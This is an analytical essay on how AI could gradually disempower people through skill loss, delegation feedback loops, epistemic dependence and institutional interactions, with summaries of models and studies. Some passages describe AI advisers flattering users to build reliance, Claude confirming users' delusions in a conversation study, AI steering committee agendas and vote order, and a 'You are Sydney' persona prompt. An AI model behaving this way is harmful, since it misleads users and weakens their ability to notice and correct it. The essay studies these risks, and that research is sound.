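A much larger study, of 26,811 pupils in one county in central China, found a similar difference between assisted and unassisted work. Hannon reports in *AI Use Contributes to Global Decline in Student Reading Skills, OECD Says* that AI use raised homework grades, but closed-book exam performance then fell sharply.

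Some workers keep what they learn from AI. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer support agents whose software suggested replies. The agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour with the software. When it went down, agents who had used it for some time still worked faster than they had before they got it. The AI had learned from the company's best agents, so its users saw good examples all day as they read each suggestion and decided whether to send it. Using AI made these agents better at working without it, which is the reverse of the loop's third step.

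None of these studies covers more than a small part of a career. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, say they know of no multi-year record of how people's thinking changes under sustained AI use. Longer studies also tend not to measure skill directly. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and found that the share who consulted AI about difficult problems reached 74%, but its evidence of lost skill is people's confidence in their own abilities. Someone who becomes less confident may have lost skill, or may have seen how good the AI is.

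### A model with two outcomes

Because the experiments are short, researchers have turned to mathematical models to ask where the loop might lead. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, track two quantities that both run from 0 to 1: human skill *H* and the share of tasks that people delegate, *D*. Skill changes according to

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*.

The first term is learning. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, 1 − *D*, and they learn slowly if they know very little or have almost nothing left to learn. The small number ε lets someone with no skill start again. The second term is forgetting, which is faster when people delegate more. Delegation changes according to

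d*D*/d*t* = γ(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + δ*D*(1 − *D*)*D̄*.

Here *K* is AI's ability as a fraction of an expert's. People delegate more if AI is better than they are (*K* > *H*) and less if it is worse. They also copy each other, so each person's delegation rises with the population's average, *D̄*. The parameters α, β, γ and δ set the speeds of learning, forgetting, adoption and imitation.

As long as *K* is below 1, this system has two stable outcomes: people either have full skill and delegate nothing, or have no skill and delegate everything. Any mixture eventually drifts toward one of these outcomes, depending on people's initial skill and level of delegation.

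Park and colleagues then simulate 100 people over 200 time steps, with some random variation. When AI's ability is below 0.80, average skill ends above 0.80. It ends at 0.59 when AI's ability is 0.85, at 0.16 when it is 0.90 and at 0.05 when it is 0.95. A small improvement in AI reduces human skill most when AI's ability is around 0.85, so they call this the critical threshold.

They also test two ways of giving people more practice when AI's ability is 0.90:

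| Condition | Average skill at the end |
|---|---|
| AI always works | 0.13 |
| AI is unavailable 25% of the time | 0.35 |
| AI fails 5% of the time, no required practice | 0.16 |
| The same, but people do 20% of tasks unaided | 0.31 |
| The same, but people do 40% of tasks unaided | 0.53 |

Periodic AI failures make people more skilled because each failure forces them to do the work themselves. Park and colleagues report that the 20% rule, equivalent to one day a week without AI, preserves 92% more capability than no rule. That figure is correct, but the simulated people start with a skill of 0.8 and still lose more than 60% of it under the rule.

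### Where the threshold comes from

The threshold of 0.85 depends heavily on how the simulation is set up. In the equations, the high-skill outcome remains stable until AI's ability, *K*, reaches 1. Park and colleagues attribute the lower threshold in the simulation to random variation, which pushes some people past the point where their skill can recover. But the starting point matters at least as much. Everyone begins with a skill of about 0.8 and delegates about 10% of tasks, so an AI with an ability of 0.85 is already better than most of them. When the two equations are solved from that starting point with the paper's baseline rates and no randomness, skill recovers fully if *K* is 0.7 and collapses if it is 0.8. When Park and colleagues start people at a skill of 0.95 with almost no delegation, skill stays near its maximum for every *K* below 1.

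The model therefore supports the more modest claim that people are at risk when AI is better than they currently are, even if it isn't as good as an expert. For beginners, that could happen long before 0.85.

Park and colleagues estimate the speed of forgetting from one observation in each of four fields: education, colonoscopy, navigation and aviation. For colonoscopy, a 21% decline over 12 weeks gives a rate of about 2% a week. Because a rate can always be chosen to fit a single observation, the match is no evidence that the model is right, as they acknowledge. At the same rate, the Polish doctors would lose nearly two-thirds of their skill in a year, which nobody has observed.

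Some of the four observations also don't measure forgetting. The education figure comes from the Turkish students, who were learning new material. For aviation, 38% of pilots failed certain simulator tasks, and Park and colleagues treat this as a 38% loss of skill, although a pilot could fail after getting only slightly worse. The same research found that pilots kept their manual control of the aircraft well while their ability to keep track of the situation declined, a difference that a single number for "skill" doesn't capture.

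The main test of the model uses mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international tests of 15-year-olds. With just three parameters, the model closely fits 102 scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022 (R² = 0.946, where 1 is a perfect fit). But the test uses each country's internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. Having the internet at home is very different from having a machine solve one's equations, and nearly all the data predate chatbots that could do so. Internet use also rose in most countries over these years along with many other things that might have affected mathematics scores.

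### What has happened since GPT-4

According to Park and colleagues' table, AI crossed the threshold years ago. The table divides AI models' scores on tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law by human experts' scores. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. If the threshold applied to people in general, they should now be losing skill steeply in the fields these tests cover.

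PISA scores offer a rough check because the latest round took place in 2025. Mathematics scores in OECD countries fell by 9 points from 2022 to 2025, after a record fall of 15 points from 2018 to 2022, according to the OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026). The decline slowed from nearly 4 points a year to 3, though the earlier period included pandemic school closures. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* shows that reading scores fell by about 14 points from 2022 to 2025, while science scores didn't change. Reading scores have fallen by 28 points since 2015, with about half of that decline coming after 2022.

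The reading scores are worrying, but the results across the three subjects don't look like a general collapse. AI's role in the scores is also unclear. In all, 46% of the students said they used chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, but Hannon reports that the OECD's education director, Andreas Schleicher, attributed hasty reading to digitalization and screen use in general. The Indian Express' *Math and reading scores fall to record lows* adds that students who used AI to learn tended to do better if someone had taught them to judge its output, though schools that teach this may also be better in other ways.

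This check doesn't rule out the model, partly because the model is so hard to test. Its time steps have no fixed length, so a collapse that hasn't happened after three years could still happen after thirty. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis rather than an established fact. Showing whether skill drops suddenly or declines gradually would require studies that follow the same people for years, with different amounts of delegation.

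### Models with and without the feedback

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, show what the feedback contributes by first leaving it out. Suppose an employer decides what fraction *p* of her tasks a worker delegates, and Δ measures how strong forgetting is relative to learning. Her skill then settles at

(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p* + Δ*p*).

If Δ is 2, a worker's skill declines until it levels off, at 0.67 if she delegates 20% of her tasks and at 0.33 if she delegates half.

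If the worker instead delegates more whenever AI does better than her, her skill goes to either 1 or 0. Suppose she and the AI both start at 0.5. She recovers full skill if she initially delegates less than a third of her tasks, and loses all of it if she delegates more. If they both start at 0.8, the threshold falls to one-ninth. Better AI makes the low-skill outcome easier to reach. Her results can improve for some time before they become worse than if she had never used AI.

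Huang and Vishnoi find the same two outcomes in versions of the model where people also learn from the AI while delegating. They don't fit the model to data, so the figures of one-third and one-ninth are only illustrations. But the comparison isolates the effect of the loop. No experiment has done this, because researchers usually decide how much AI each group gets.

In other models, the decline in human ability doesn't reinforce itself. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) links human cognition, data quality and AI capability. As people rely more on AI, they produce less good material for it to learn from, so the AI may get worse too. But the modelers choose the degree of reliance, and AI capability doesn't appear in the equation for human cognition, so people's ability settles at a level that depends on the chosen reliance, whatever happens to the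 AI.

The model by Jolakoski and colleagues allows AI to make people's thinking better as well as worse. It separates fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems) from crystallized intelligence (accumulated knowledge), and each supports the other. In one case, AI weakens reasoning by an amount *n* but also increases how much knowledge people gain from the reasoning they do, by an amount *p*. Both abilities decline if *p* is less than *n*, and both improve if *p* is more than about 1.9 times *n*. In between, people know more but reason less well. On a scale like that of IQ tests, with *n* at 0.5, the long-run changes are:

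| *p* | Change in reasoning | Change in knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −5.8 | −4.1 |
| 0.70 | −2.1 | +3.4 |
| 1.20 | +2.3 | +12.2 |

The feedback in this model comes from the ratio of AI's ability to people's. If people's ability declines while AI's stays the same, the ratio rises and AI's effect on people gets stronger, whether that effect is good or bad. The model also has a tipping point, at which AI has weakened the link from reasoning to knowledge so much that the stable state in which people keep both abilities disappears.

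Jolakoski and colleagues chose the sizes of AI's effects instead of measuring them, so their model doesn't show which row of the table applies to real people. It does explain how the Turkish students and the customer support agents could both be typical. The outcome depends on whether people still do the thinking that builds knowledge while they use AI, and a chatbot that gives hints leaves more of that thinking to them than one that gives answers.

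Evidence for the loop's last step, in which less skilled people delegate more, is thin but consistent with the models. Park and colleagues cite research on GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, which found that programmers accepted 30% of its suggestions at first and 34% six months later, and that less experienced programmers accepted more of them. The increase might have happened only because the tool improved or people learned when to trust it.

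### When AI sets the pace

Organizations can become dependent on AI even if their staff lose no skills. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that once AI-managed operations set the pace, a company needs more AI to keep up. In their account, AI starts by writing emails, then coordinates projects and supervises departments, and eventually manages supply chains too complex for any person.

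Suppose a purchasing department makes 100 decisions a day and its manager can check 50 of them. AI then allows the department to make 10,000 a day, so the manager can check only 0.5%. Checking half would take 100 managers, which would cost more than the AI saves, so the department buys a second AI to check the first. If that allows the department to make 100,000 decisions a day, the manager can check only 0.05%.

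The manager is as skilled as ever, so extra practice wouldn't restore her control. The organizational loop therefore differs from the individual one, although each can strengthen the other. For example, a manager who sees so few decisions has little chance to learn to recognize bad ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that faster, more complex operations create a need for more AI, which makes operations faster and more complex again. Other parts of their account don't describe feedback loops. They say that companies that refuse to let AI guide their decisions will fall behind those that accept it, which is ordinary competitive pressure. They also compare AI to a power grid, which a country can't switch off without enormous harm, so reliance on it is hard to reverse.

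This claim rests on reasoning rather than measurements, and it probably applies much better to some activities than to others. The loop is likely to be strongest where both sides of a transaction are software. Automated traders, for example, already buy and sell shares in fractions of a second, far too quickly for a person to approve each trade. But concrete takes days to harden, crops take months to grow and a patient can see only one surgeon at a time. In work like this, AI can speed up the planning without setting the pace of the whole operation.

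### Could a society take the work back?

A society can keep a skill that nearly all of its members have lost, such as building wooden boats, if some people still practice it and can teach others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly says that delegating control to AI isn't on its own permanent disempowerment if people keep the right to decide, have something to replace the AI with, and have institutions that can change the arrangement.

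Conversely, society can lose the ability to do without AI even while individuals keep their skills. Suppose 1,000 caseworkers process a country's benefit claims until AI takes over. If the agency then hires nobody and 5% of the remaining caseworkers leave each year, about 600 are left after ten years. If the number of claims has tripled, those 600 could process only a fifth of them, even if they had lost no skill. If each had also become a fifth slower, they could process 16%. In this example, forgetting reduces capacity much less than departures and the growth in claims do, but the experiments on doctors and students measure only forgetting.

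Park and colleagues say that a society that delegated for a decade could need centuries of practice without AI to recover its skill, and that getting from no skill to half of full skill would take about 2,000 steps in their model. But with the same settings and no delegation, their learning equation gives about 92 steps, because learning speeds up as skill returns. Forgetting isn't much faster, since skill takes about 92 steps to fall from 0.8 to 0.05 under full delegation.

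People in the model stay dependent because they keep delegating as long as a better AI is available, not because they have become unable to learn. As with Sahoo's reversibility threshold, the obstacle to recovery is then the difficulty of rebuilding expertise, which would depend heavily on whether enough teachers, manuals and working examples remained. In Park and colleagues' simulation, newcomers start with the average skill of the people already there, so each generation begins lower than the last. When newcomers instead start at a fixed level of 0.5, as they might if schools kept up their standards, skill still declines, but more slowly.

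The effect of lost skill also changes as AI improves. While AI and people are about equally good at a task, a small loss of skill can decide whether someone keeps doing it, so the feedback loop can be strong. The colonoscopy results suggest that one cycle of delegation and skill loss might take only a few months. If AI becomes far better than any expert, people will delegate whether or not they have lost any skill. Losing skill then causes little further delegation, and mainly makes it harder for people to take the task back if they later have a reason to.

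## Dependence on AI for information and the ability to notice decline

People will try to take work back from AI only if they realize that something has gone wrong. Most of what they know about the economy, the government and even their own health comes from others, through news, statistics and expert advice. If AI supplies more of this information, people may depend on it even to judge how much influence they still have. Epistemic dependence is this reliance on AI for the information and judgments people use to understand their situation.

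Losing leverage, tax contributions, ownership or skill removes only some of the ways people can respond. Dependence on AI for information could weaken all of them at once, because strikes, votes and shareholder revolts each begin with somebody noticing a problem. In the earlier example of a yearly loop with a gain of 0.9, the loss would grow to about 6.9 points if the public took ten years to respond, compared with 4.7 if it took five.

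The proposed loop starts when a person gets more of her news, analysis and advice from AI. Even if the AI never lies to her, she catches fewer of its mistakes and omissions because she consults fewer other sources, and she is slower to notice that she has lost influence over something. Since she hasn't seen anything go wrong, she relies on AI for more.

Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people would notice gradual disempowerment and stop it. Their main reply is that people might notice it and still fail to stop it, because companies that profit from AI would use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion. Dependence on AI for information is a separate reason for doubt, because it could keep people from noticing the change they would need to resist.

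### Fewer independent checks

Someone who rarely checks an AI's answers can easily overestimate its accuracy. Suppose 50 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are wrong. A user who checks 400 of the answers will find about 20 mistakes, and a user who checks 40 will find about two. Unless the second user allows for how little she checks, the chatbot will look ten times as reliable to her as to the first user. That gives her a reason to check even less, which could make the process self-reinforcing.

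Most people don't yet get their news from AI chatbots. The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026 surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. The share who used chatbots for news at least weekly rose from 7% to 10% in a year, according to the University of Oxford, though Press Gazette notes that it didn't rise in the UK or the US. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 44% of people who use chatbots for news trust AI-generated news, and only 4% regularly click through to the original sources.

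Overall trust in news has fallen to 37%, the lowest since the institute began measuring it in 2015. A person who stops reading newspapers because she distrusts them loses an independent check on AI, even if AI had nothing to do with her decision.

Checks also become less useful when everybody relies on the same few models, because people then make the same mistakes. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, connect this to Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority votes. If 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all adopt the answer of an AI that is right 80% of the time, each voter becomes more accurate, but the majority's accuracy falls to 80%.

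Real voters were never fully independent, since they read the same newspapers. But a newspaper's mistakes are public, so competitors can point them out, while a chatbot makes its mistakes in millions of private conversations. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also describe the opposite danger, that an AI adapts to each user and confirms what they already think. They cite research in which models gave less accurate answers to users who had signaled that they believed a piece of misinformation, which would mean that the people who most need correction are the least likely to get it.

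Institutions could also lose their ability to notice problems. Public agencies learn about them partly from complaints and comments, which used to take enough effort to write that the number stayed manageable. If one person can use AI to submit thousands of plausible comments, officials may be unable to pick out the citizens with real losses. The agency could sort the comments with its own AI, but that AI would then decide which complaints officials saw.

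There might also be less human knowledge to check AI against. The economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar call this possibility *knowledge collapse* in a 2026 model. People who work something out for themselves also add a little to shared knowledge, for example by explaining it to others. AI that gives very accurate personal advice removes the reason to make that effort, so shared knowledge shrinks. According to MIT's summary, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, but very accurate AI can do more harm than good, and there is a tipping point in the stock of shared knowledge.

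*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that the outcome depends on how much people reduce their effort when AI improves, which nobody has measured. It also objects that the model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge. The second objection is strong now that AI does a growing amount of research. But even if AI produced general knowledge, people could still lose the ability to check AI if few of them understood that knowledge.

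### A model of advice

An AI that can only give advice seems safe, because people are free to ignore it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, shows what this misses by treating a person's reliance on the adviser as something that changes over time. Let *e* be the share of her behavior that follows the advice. After each round of advice, it becomes

*e*′ = (1 − δ)*e* + η(1 − *e*).

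Here δ is the fraction of her reliance that fades each round, and η is the fraction of her remaining independence that the adviser's messages turn into reliance. If η is 0.10 and δ is 0.05, a person who starts with no reliance follows the advice 10% of the time after one round, 37% after five and 54% after ten. Her reliance stops growing when the amount gained equals the amount that fades, which happens at

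*e* = η/(η + δ) = 0.10/0.15,

or two-thirds.

Oberman calls this a feedback loop, but when η is fixed, reliance grows more slowly as it rises and eventually levels off. The next message adds 10 percentage points to the reliance of someone who follows none of the advice, but only 5 to that of someone who already follows half. Reliance becomes self-reinforcing only if it makes the person easier to influence, perhaps because she checks less. If η is 0.02 for someone with no reliance and rises by 0.02 for every 10 points of reliance, with δ still at 0.05, her reliance settles at 78%, compared with 29% if η had stayed at 0.02.

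The adviser may have a reason to increase η. In Oberman's model, its reward is the user's approval, and users who already rely on it rate the same answer more highly. Each round, the adviser can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance, for example by flattering the user. Building reliance lowers approval now and raises it slightly in every later round, so it increases the adviser's total reward only if the relationship lasts long enough and the adviser gives enough weight to later rounds. In one of Oberman's examples, this happens in sessions of 16 rounds but not 15. The same AI could therefore be harmless in short sessions and build dependence once it has a long memory.

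Oberman also examines a cap, a fixed limit on *e* that nothing in the conversation can change. A cap limits how much a person can lose if the advice becomes harmful, because she still makes most decisions herself. It doesn't reverse harm already done, and even a small influence can add up when a mistake is permanent. If a hostile adviser recommends the same irreversible mistake every round and the person follows 5% of its advice, she has a 64% chance of making the mistake within 20 rounds. The adviser still has a reason to build reliance up to the cap, and the cap limits the influence of good advice as much as bad. A cap also doesn't stop skills from fading through disuse, and the people who would set one for a whole society use AI themselves.

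If a well-meaning AI adviser always recommends what a person would have done anyway, her life goes exactly as it would have without it. But if she follows two-thirds of the advice out of habit, she has lost much of her ability to resist if the advice gets worse, without any change she could notice.

The model leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans, such as a driver who guesses from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and picks another route. More advice could give these people more control. Oberman also chose the parameters to illustrate the argument rather than measuring them, so real reliance might settle well below two-thirds.

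### Evidence from conversations with Claude

The best direct evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?*, in which Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to analyze 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values. Transcripts seldom show what someone truly values or does next, so the study mainly measures disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation has one of these effects.

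| Form | Example of a severe case | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgments | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

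These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software. Claude seldom distorted beliefs by inventing facts. More often, users asked it to confirm a suspicion, it agreed emphatically, and they built on its answer.

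Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, rising sharply around June 2025, though their share stayed below 10%. Their share also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift toward those topics can't explain all of the increase. Claude's behavior may have changed, but users may also have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

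The ratings are the most direct evidence of whether people notice. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential of each of the three kinds, and to conversations in which someone seemed to have adopted a false belief. Conversations in which someone had acted against their own values scored well below average, partly because the researchers used regret as one sign that this had happened. A person who has adopted a false belief may be grateful for it and, unlike someone who regrets sending a message that Claude wrote, may not know that something went wrong.

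Such ratings could teach an AI to build dependence, as in Oberman's model. But the researchers got a less worrying result when they tested a preference model, which stands in for human raters during training. They had Claude write 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, then selected the responses the preference model scored highest. This barely changed the share of disempowering responses, so training of this kind wouldn't have created the problem or removed it.

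The study covers one company's chatbot, and the models are a year old. It looks at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether individual users become more dependent over time. It also doesn't measure influence over society. A man who lets Claude write his breakup messages may lose control of his love life without any change in how much say people have in the economy or government.

### Control over the options

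People can make every final decision and still lose influence if AI chooses their options. Moon and Boudreaux, researchers at the policy institute RAND, call this agenda control. It is one of three ways they expect AI to reduce people's collective influence. The others are disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in decisions, and AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems join the groups that decide.

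Their model uses decisive coalitions, groups that can settle a question if all their members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would lose this power without any one of its members. Moon and Boudreaux propose to track the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones and who belongs to them. Take a committee of five people that decides by majority vote:

| Change | Number of minimal coalitions | Size | Members |
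|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | People only |
| Two people leave and nobody replaces them | 3 | 2 | People only |
| AI takes two of the five seats | 10 | 3 | People only in 1, people and AI in 9 |
| AI chooses which proposals reach the vote | 10 | 3 | People only |

The last row is identical to the first. If AI picks three proposals out of 20, the five members still hold every vote, but they can't approve any of the other 17 and may not know they exist. A rule requiring a minimum number of people on the committee wouldn't help. To detect the change, an observer would have to count the AI as a member of every coalition, since nothing passes unless the AI puts it forward.

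An AI could influence the result without hiding anything, by setting the order of the votes. Suppose the committee can pay for a library, a clinic or a park. Two members prefer the library, then the clinic, then the park. Two others prefer the clinic, then the park, then the library. The fifth prefers the park, then the library, then the clinic. The library beats the clinic by 3 to 2, the clinic beats the park by 4 to 1, and the park beats the library by 3 to 2. If the committee votes between two projects and then between the winner and the third, the project that enters last always wins, so an AI that schedules the votes can choose any of the three.

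Human officials have always decided what goes on an agenda, and Oberman traces the concept of agenda control to a 1962 paper by the political scientists Bachrach and Baratz. Agenda control by AI would reach further if the same few systems shortlisted job applicants, investments, news stories and bills, and if too few people still read the full lists to notice what was missing.

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says that losing influence this way might feel like a convenience or a relief. He suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decisions the AI handles. The override rate is hard to interpret. If a committee used to reject 20 of every 100 recommendations and now rejects two, the AI may have improved or the members may have stopped checking. Someone would have to review a sample of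 the recommendations without the AI's help to find out, and epistemic dependence makes people less likely to do that.

### AI text as training data

Checking an AI's answer by looking it up online provides less independent confirmation if AI also wrote the page. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, examined more than 5 million webpages collected since 2019. After correcting for errors in AI-detection software, they estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with under 5 points a year in the two years before.

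AI text is less common on the sites that people and other websites rely on most. It appears on about 12% of pages on the most central sites, such as those of Wikimedia and the European Union, and on about 27% of pages on the least connected ones. These estimates include pages that a person wrote and AI only revised, which can still be good independent sources.

AI's share of new writing may have stopped growing. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports the firm Graphite's estimate that AI has been the main author of about half of new English-language articles since early 2025. AI's share of all text on the web could still rise for years, as new articles join older ones that people wrote. But readers may not see much of the AI text, because AI-written articles do far worse in search than human ones, according to The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet.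 But then something unexpected happened* (2026).

AI developers also train models on webpages, so earlier models help shape later ones. The best-known example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Microsoft changed the chatbot within weeks, but by then users had posted its conversations online and journalists had written about them.

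Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, asked 12 models from five companies to write animal stories. Newer models could imitate the Sydney persona when the only instruction about their identity was "You are Sydney". One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, even reproduced Sydney's habit of repeating nearly identical phrases. That habit was probably a side effect of a wrong setting in the original chatbot, which a different company had run two years earlier.

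The Sydney persona shows that AI-made culture can survive from one generation of models to the next, but not that it displaces human culture. The persona spread mainly through people who found it fascinating, and models usually adopt it only when asked. For this loop to reduce human influence, AI text would have to crowd out what people write, or change what they believe and want. Developers can slow the loop by giving more weight to human-written sources, if they can still identify them.

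### Does AI also help people notice?

AI can improve people's judgment as well as weaken it. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand studied 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. A short conversation in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against the theory reduced belief by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues found that forecasters with access to an AI assistant were roughly a quarter more accurate than forecasters with a weaker one.

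In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna and colleagues (2024) tested whether ChatGPT's fact checks helped people tell true headlines from false ones. ChatGPT identified most false headlines correctly, but its fact checks didn't help people overall. When it wrongly called a true headline false, people believed that headline less. Today's AI would make fewer such mistakes, but the people in the experiment were poor at catching the ones ChatGPT made.

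In these experiments, AI corrected people's mistakes about the world. The loop concerns the overlapping ability to see AI's mistakes and its influence over them. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer can ask AI whether her lease is fair, and a voter can ask what a 2,000-page budget would do to her town. Neither would have checked before, so for them AI adds a check instead of replacing one. They can also put the same question to competing AIs, which helps insofar as the AIs make different mistakes. Boudreaux says his agency has grown with AI, although he works out his ideas before asking it anything because he worries he will accept whatever it suggests. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) similarly cites evidence that carefully designed AI can support learning over time.

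There is good evidence that people accept errors from AI and sometimes prefer an AI that misleads them. There is much weaker evidence that people who rely on AI are slower to recognize a loss of influence, and public anger about AI suggests that many of them recognize at least part of it. The loop is therefore probably weak across society today, when most people still get their news from other sources. It could be stronger for heavy individual users, whose habits can change within months, and inside organizations where AI already prepares most of the options people choose from.

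### Would economic figures reveal the decline?

Some signs of decline don't depend on what people feel or what an AI tells them. Governments compile economic statistics from payrolls, tax records and surveys, and anyone can look them up. But the most familiar figures could be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which rapid growth hides people's loss of economic influence, because output rises while more and more of it serves AI systems' own operations. Suppose an economy changes as follows, after adjusting for inflation:

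| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 400 |
| Household spending | 70 (70% of output) | 140 (35%) |
| Workers' pay | 60 (60%) | 80 (20%) |

Output has quadrupled, households buy twice as much and workers earn a third more. These totals all look good, but household purchases and workers' earnings have both fallen sharply as percentages of output. Statistics offices already publish both percentages, and it made national news when American workers' pay and benefits fell just below half of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. A large loss of income relative to the whole economy would therefore be hard to miss. Agreeing on its cause is harder, as the long dispute over the labor share shows.

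Economic figures are a poor guide to who makes decisions, because national accounts record who paid for something but not who chose it. If AI chose what shops stocked, which products customers saw and where pension funds invested, household spending could stay at 70% of output and profits could still go to human shareholders. To measure how much influence people had lost, companies and governments would have to record how often people rejected an AI's recommendation, which alternatives they had seen, and whether their choice turned out to be better.

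## How the loops strengthen one another

Economic statistics also treat lost income as separate from lost votes or lost knowledge, although each can cause the others. A worker without wages has less to give to a union or a campaign, and a government that no longer listens to her may let the next round of automation go ahead. Most of the loops examined so far look too weak to run away by themselves, but they could do so together if losses in one caused large enough losses in the others.

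### How two weak loops can run away

Suppose people are losing both economic and political influence, each through a loop with a gain of 0.6. Alone, either loop would level off at 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, times the initial loss. Now suppose every point lost in one also causes half a point of loss in the other. A loss of 1 economic point leads to the loss of another 0.6 economic points and 0.5 political ones, or 1.1 in total. Those lead to another 1.21, then 1.33, and so on. Because the combined gain, 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, is greater than 1, the decline has no limit.

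If each point lost causes only 0.3 points of loss in the other loop, the combined gain is 0.9. The total loss then levels off at 10 points, about 5.7 economic and 4.3 political.

| Transfer in each direction | Combined gain | Eventual total from a 1-point loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | no limit |

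The case for a runaway decline therefore depends on how strong the links are, and it isn't enough to show that they exist.

Losses also have to pass in both directions. If economic losses caused political ones at a rate of 0.5, but political losses had no effect on the economy, the initial point would grow to about 5.6 and stop. In general, let *a* and *b* be the gains of the two loops, both below 1, and let *p* and *q* be the transfers in each direction. The decline has no limit if

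*pq* ≥ (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

When both gains are 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.16. Transfers of 0.8 in one direction and 0.1 in the other multiply to only 0.08, so the decline levels off even though one link is very strong. This condition also avoids part of the problem of units, because changing the unit of either kind of influence raises one transfer and lowers the other by the same factor, so their product stays the same.

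Many weak links between loops can strengthen the loops as much as one strong link. If five loops each have a gain of 0.6 and each passes a tenth of its losses to each of the other four, the combined gain is 0.6 + 4 × 0.1 = 1. But it's easy to count the same loss more than once. A fall in labor's share of income, for example, is part of both the workers' loop and the fiscal loop. Better AI can also cause two losses at the same time without either loss affecting the other.

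### Why institutions might not correct each other

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why a healthy institution might not correct an unhealthy one. People usually expect the links between institutions to make this correction possible, since governments regulate markets and culture influences governments.

Institutions can use their influence over one another for any purpose. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to sway government policy and public attitudes. Governments have seized property and controlled information to justify the seizures, and cultural movements have promoted laws that discriminated against other groups. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI might be better than people at finding ways to turn power in one area into power in another.

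The links can spread corrections as well as harm, so whether a link is harmful or helpful matters as much as how strong it is. Suppose that each economic point people lost made them more politically active and so gained them half a political point, while political influence still affected the economy at a rate of 0.5. The economic loss would then end up at about 1 point, instead of the 2.5 it would reach if the economic loop acted alone.

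The loops also strengthen one another because using one institution to relieve a problem in another can move the burden instead of removing it. The institution that provides relief gains power, so people depend more on its continuing to serve them.

Finally, the same incentives affect every institution at once. AI companies resist regulation to protect their profits, countries compete to develop AI, and some people who have romantic relationships with AI try to reduce the stigma. These incentives are an outside pressure, like the cheaper robots in the hammer story, so they don't raise the combined gain. But they make it less likely that one institution will rescue another, because a government that is replacing its own officials with AI may be unable to stop companies from doing the same.

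### Redistribution as a moved burden

Redistribution is the main example Kulveit and colleagues give of a moved burden. If AI takes most people's jobs, a government could tax the profits and pay everyone an income. Take a household whose total income stays the same:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $54,000 | $6,000 |
| Government payments | $6,000 | $54,000 |
| Total income | $60,000 | $60,000 |
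| Loss if the government halves its payments | $3,000 (5%) | $27,000 (45%) |

The household can buy as much as before, so the policy has achieved its aim. But the household now depends on money from a government that no longer needs its taxes. If the government stopped serving people well, they would have much more to lose by opposing it.

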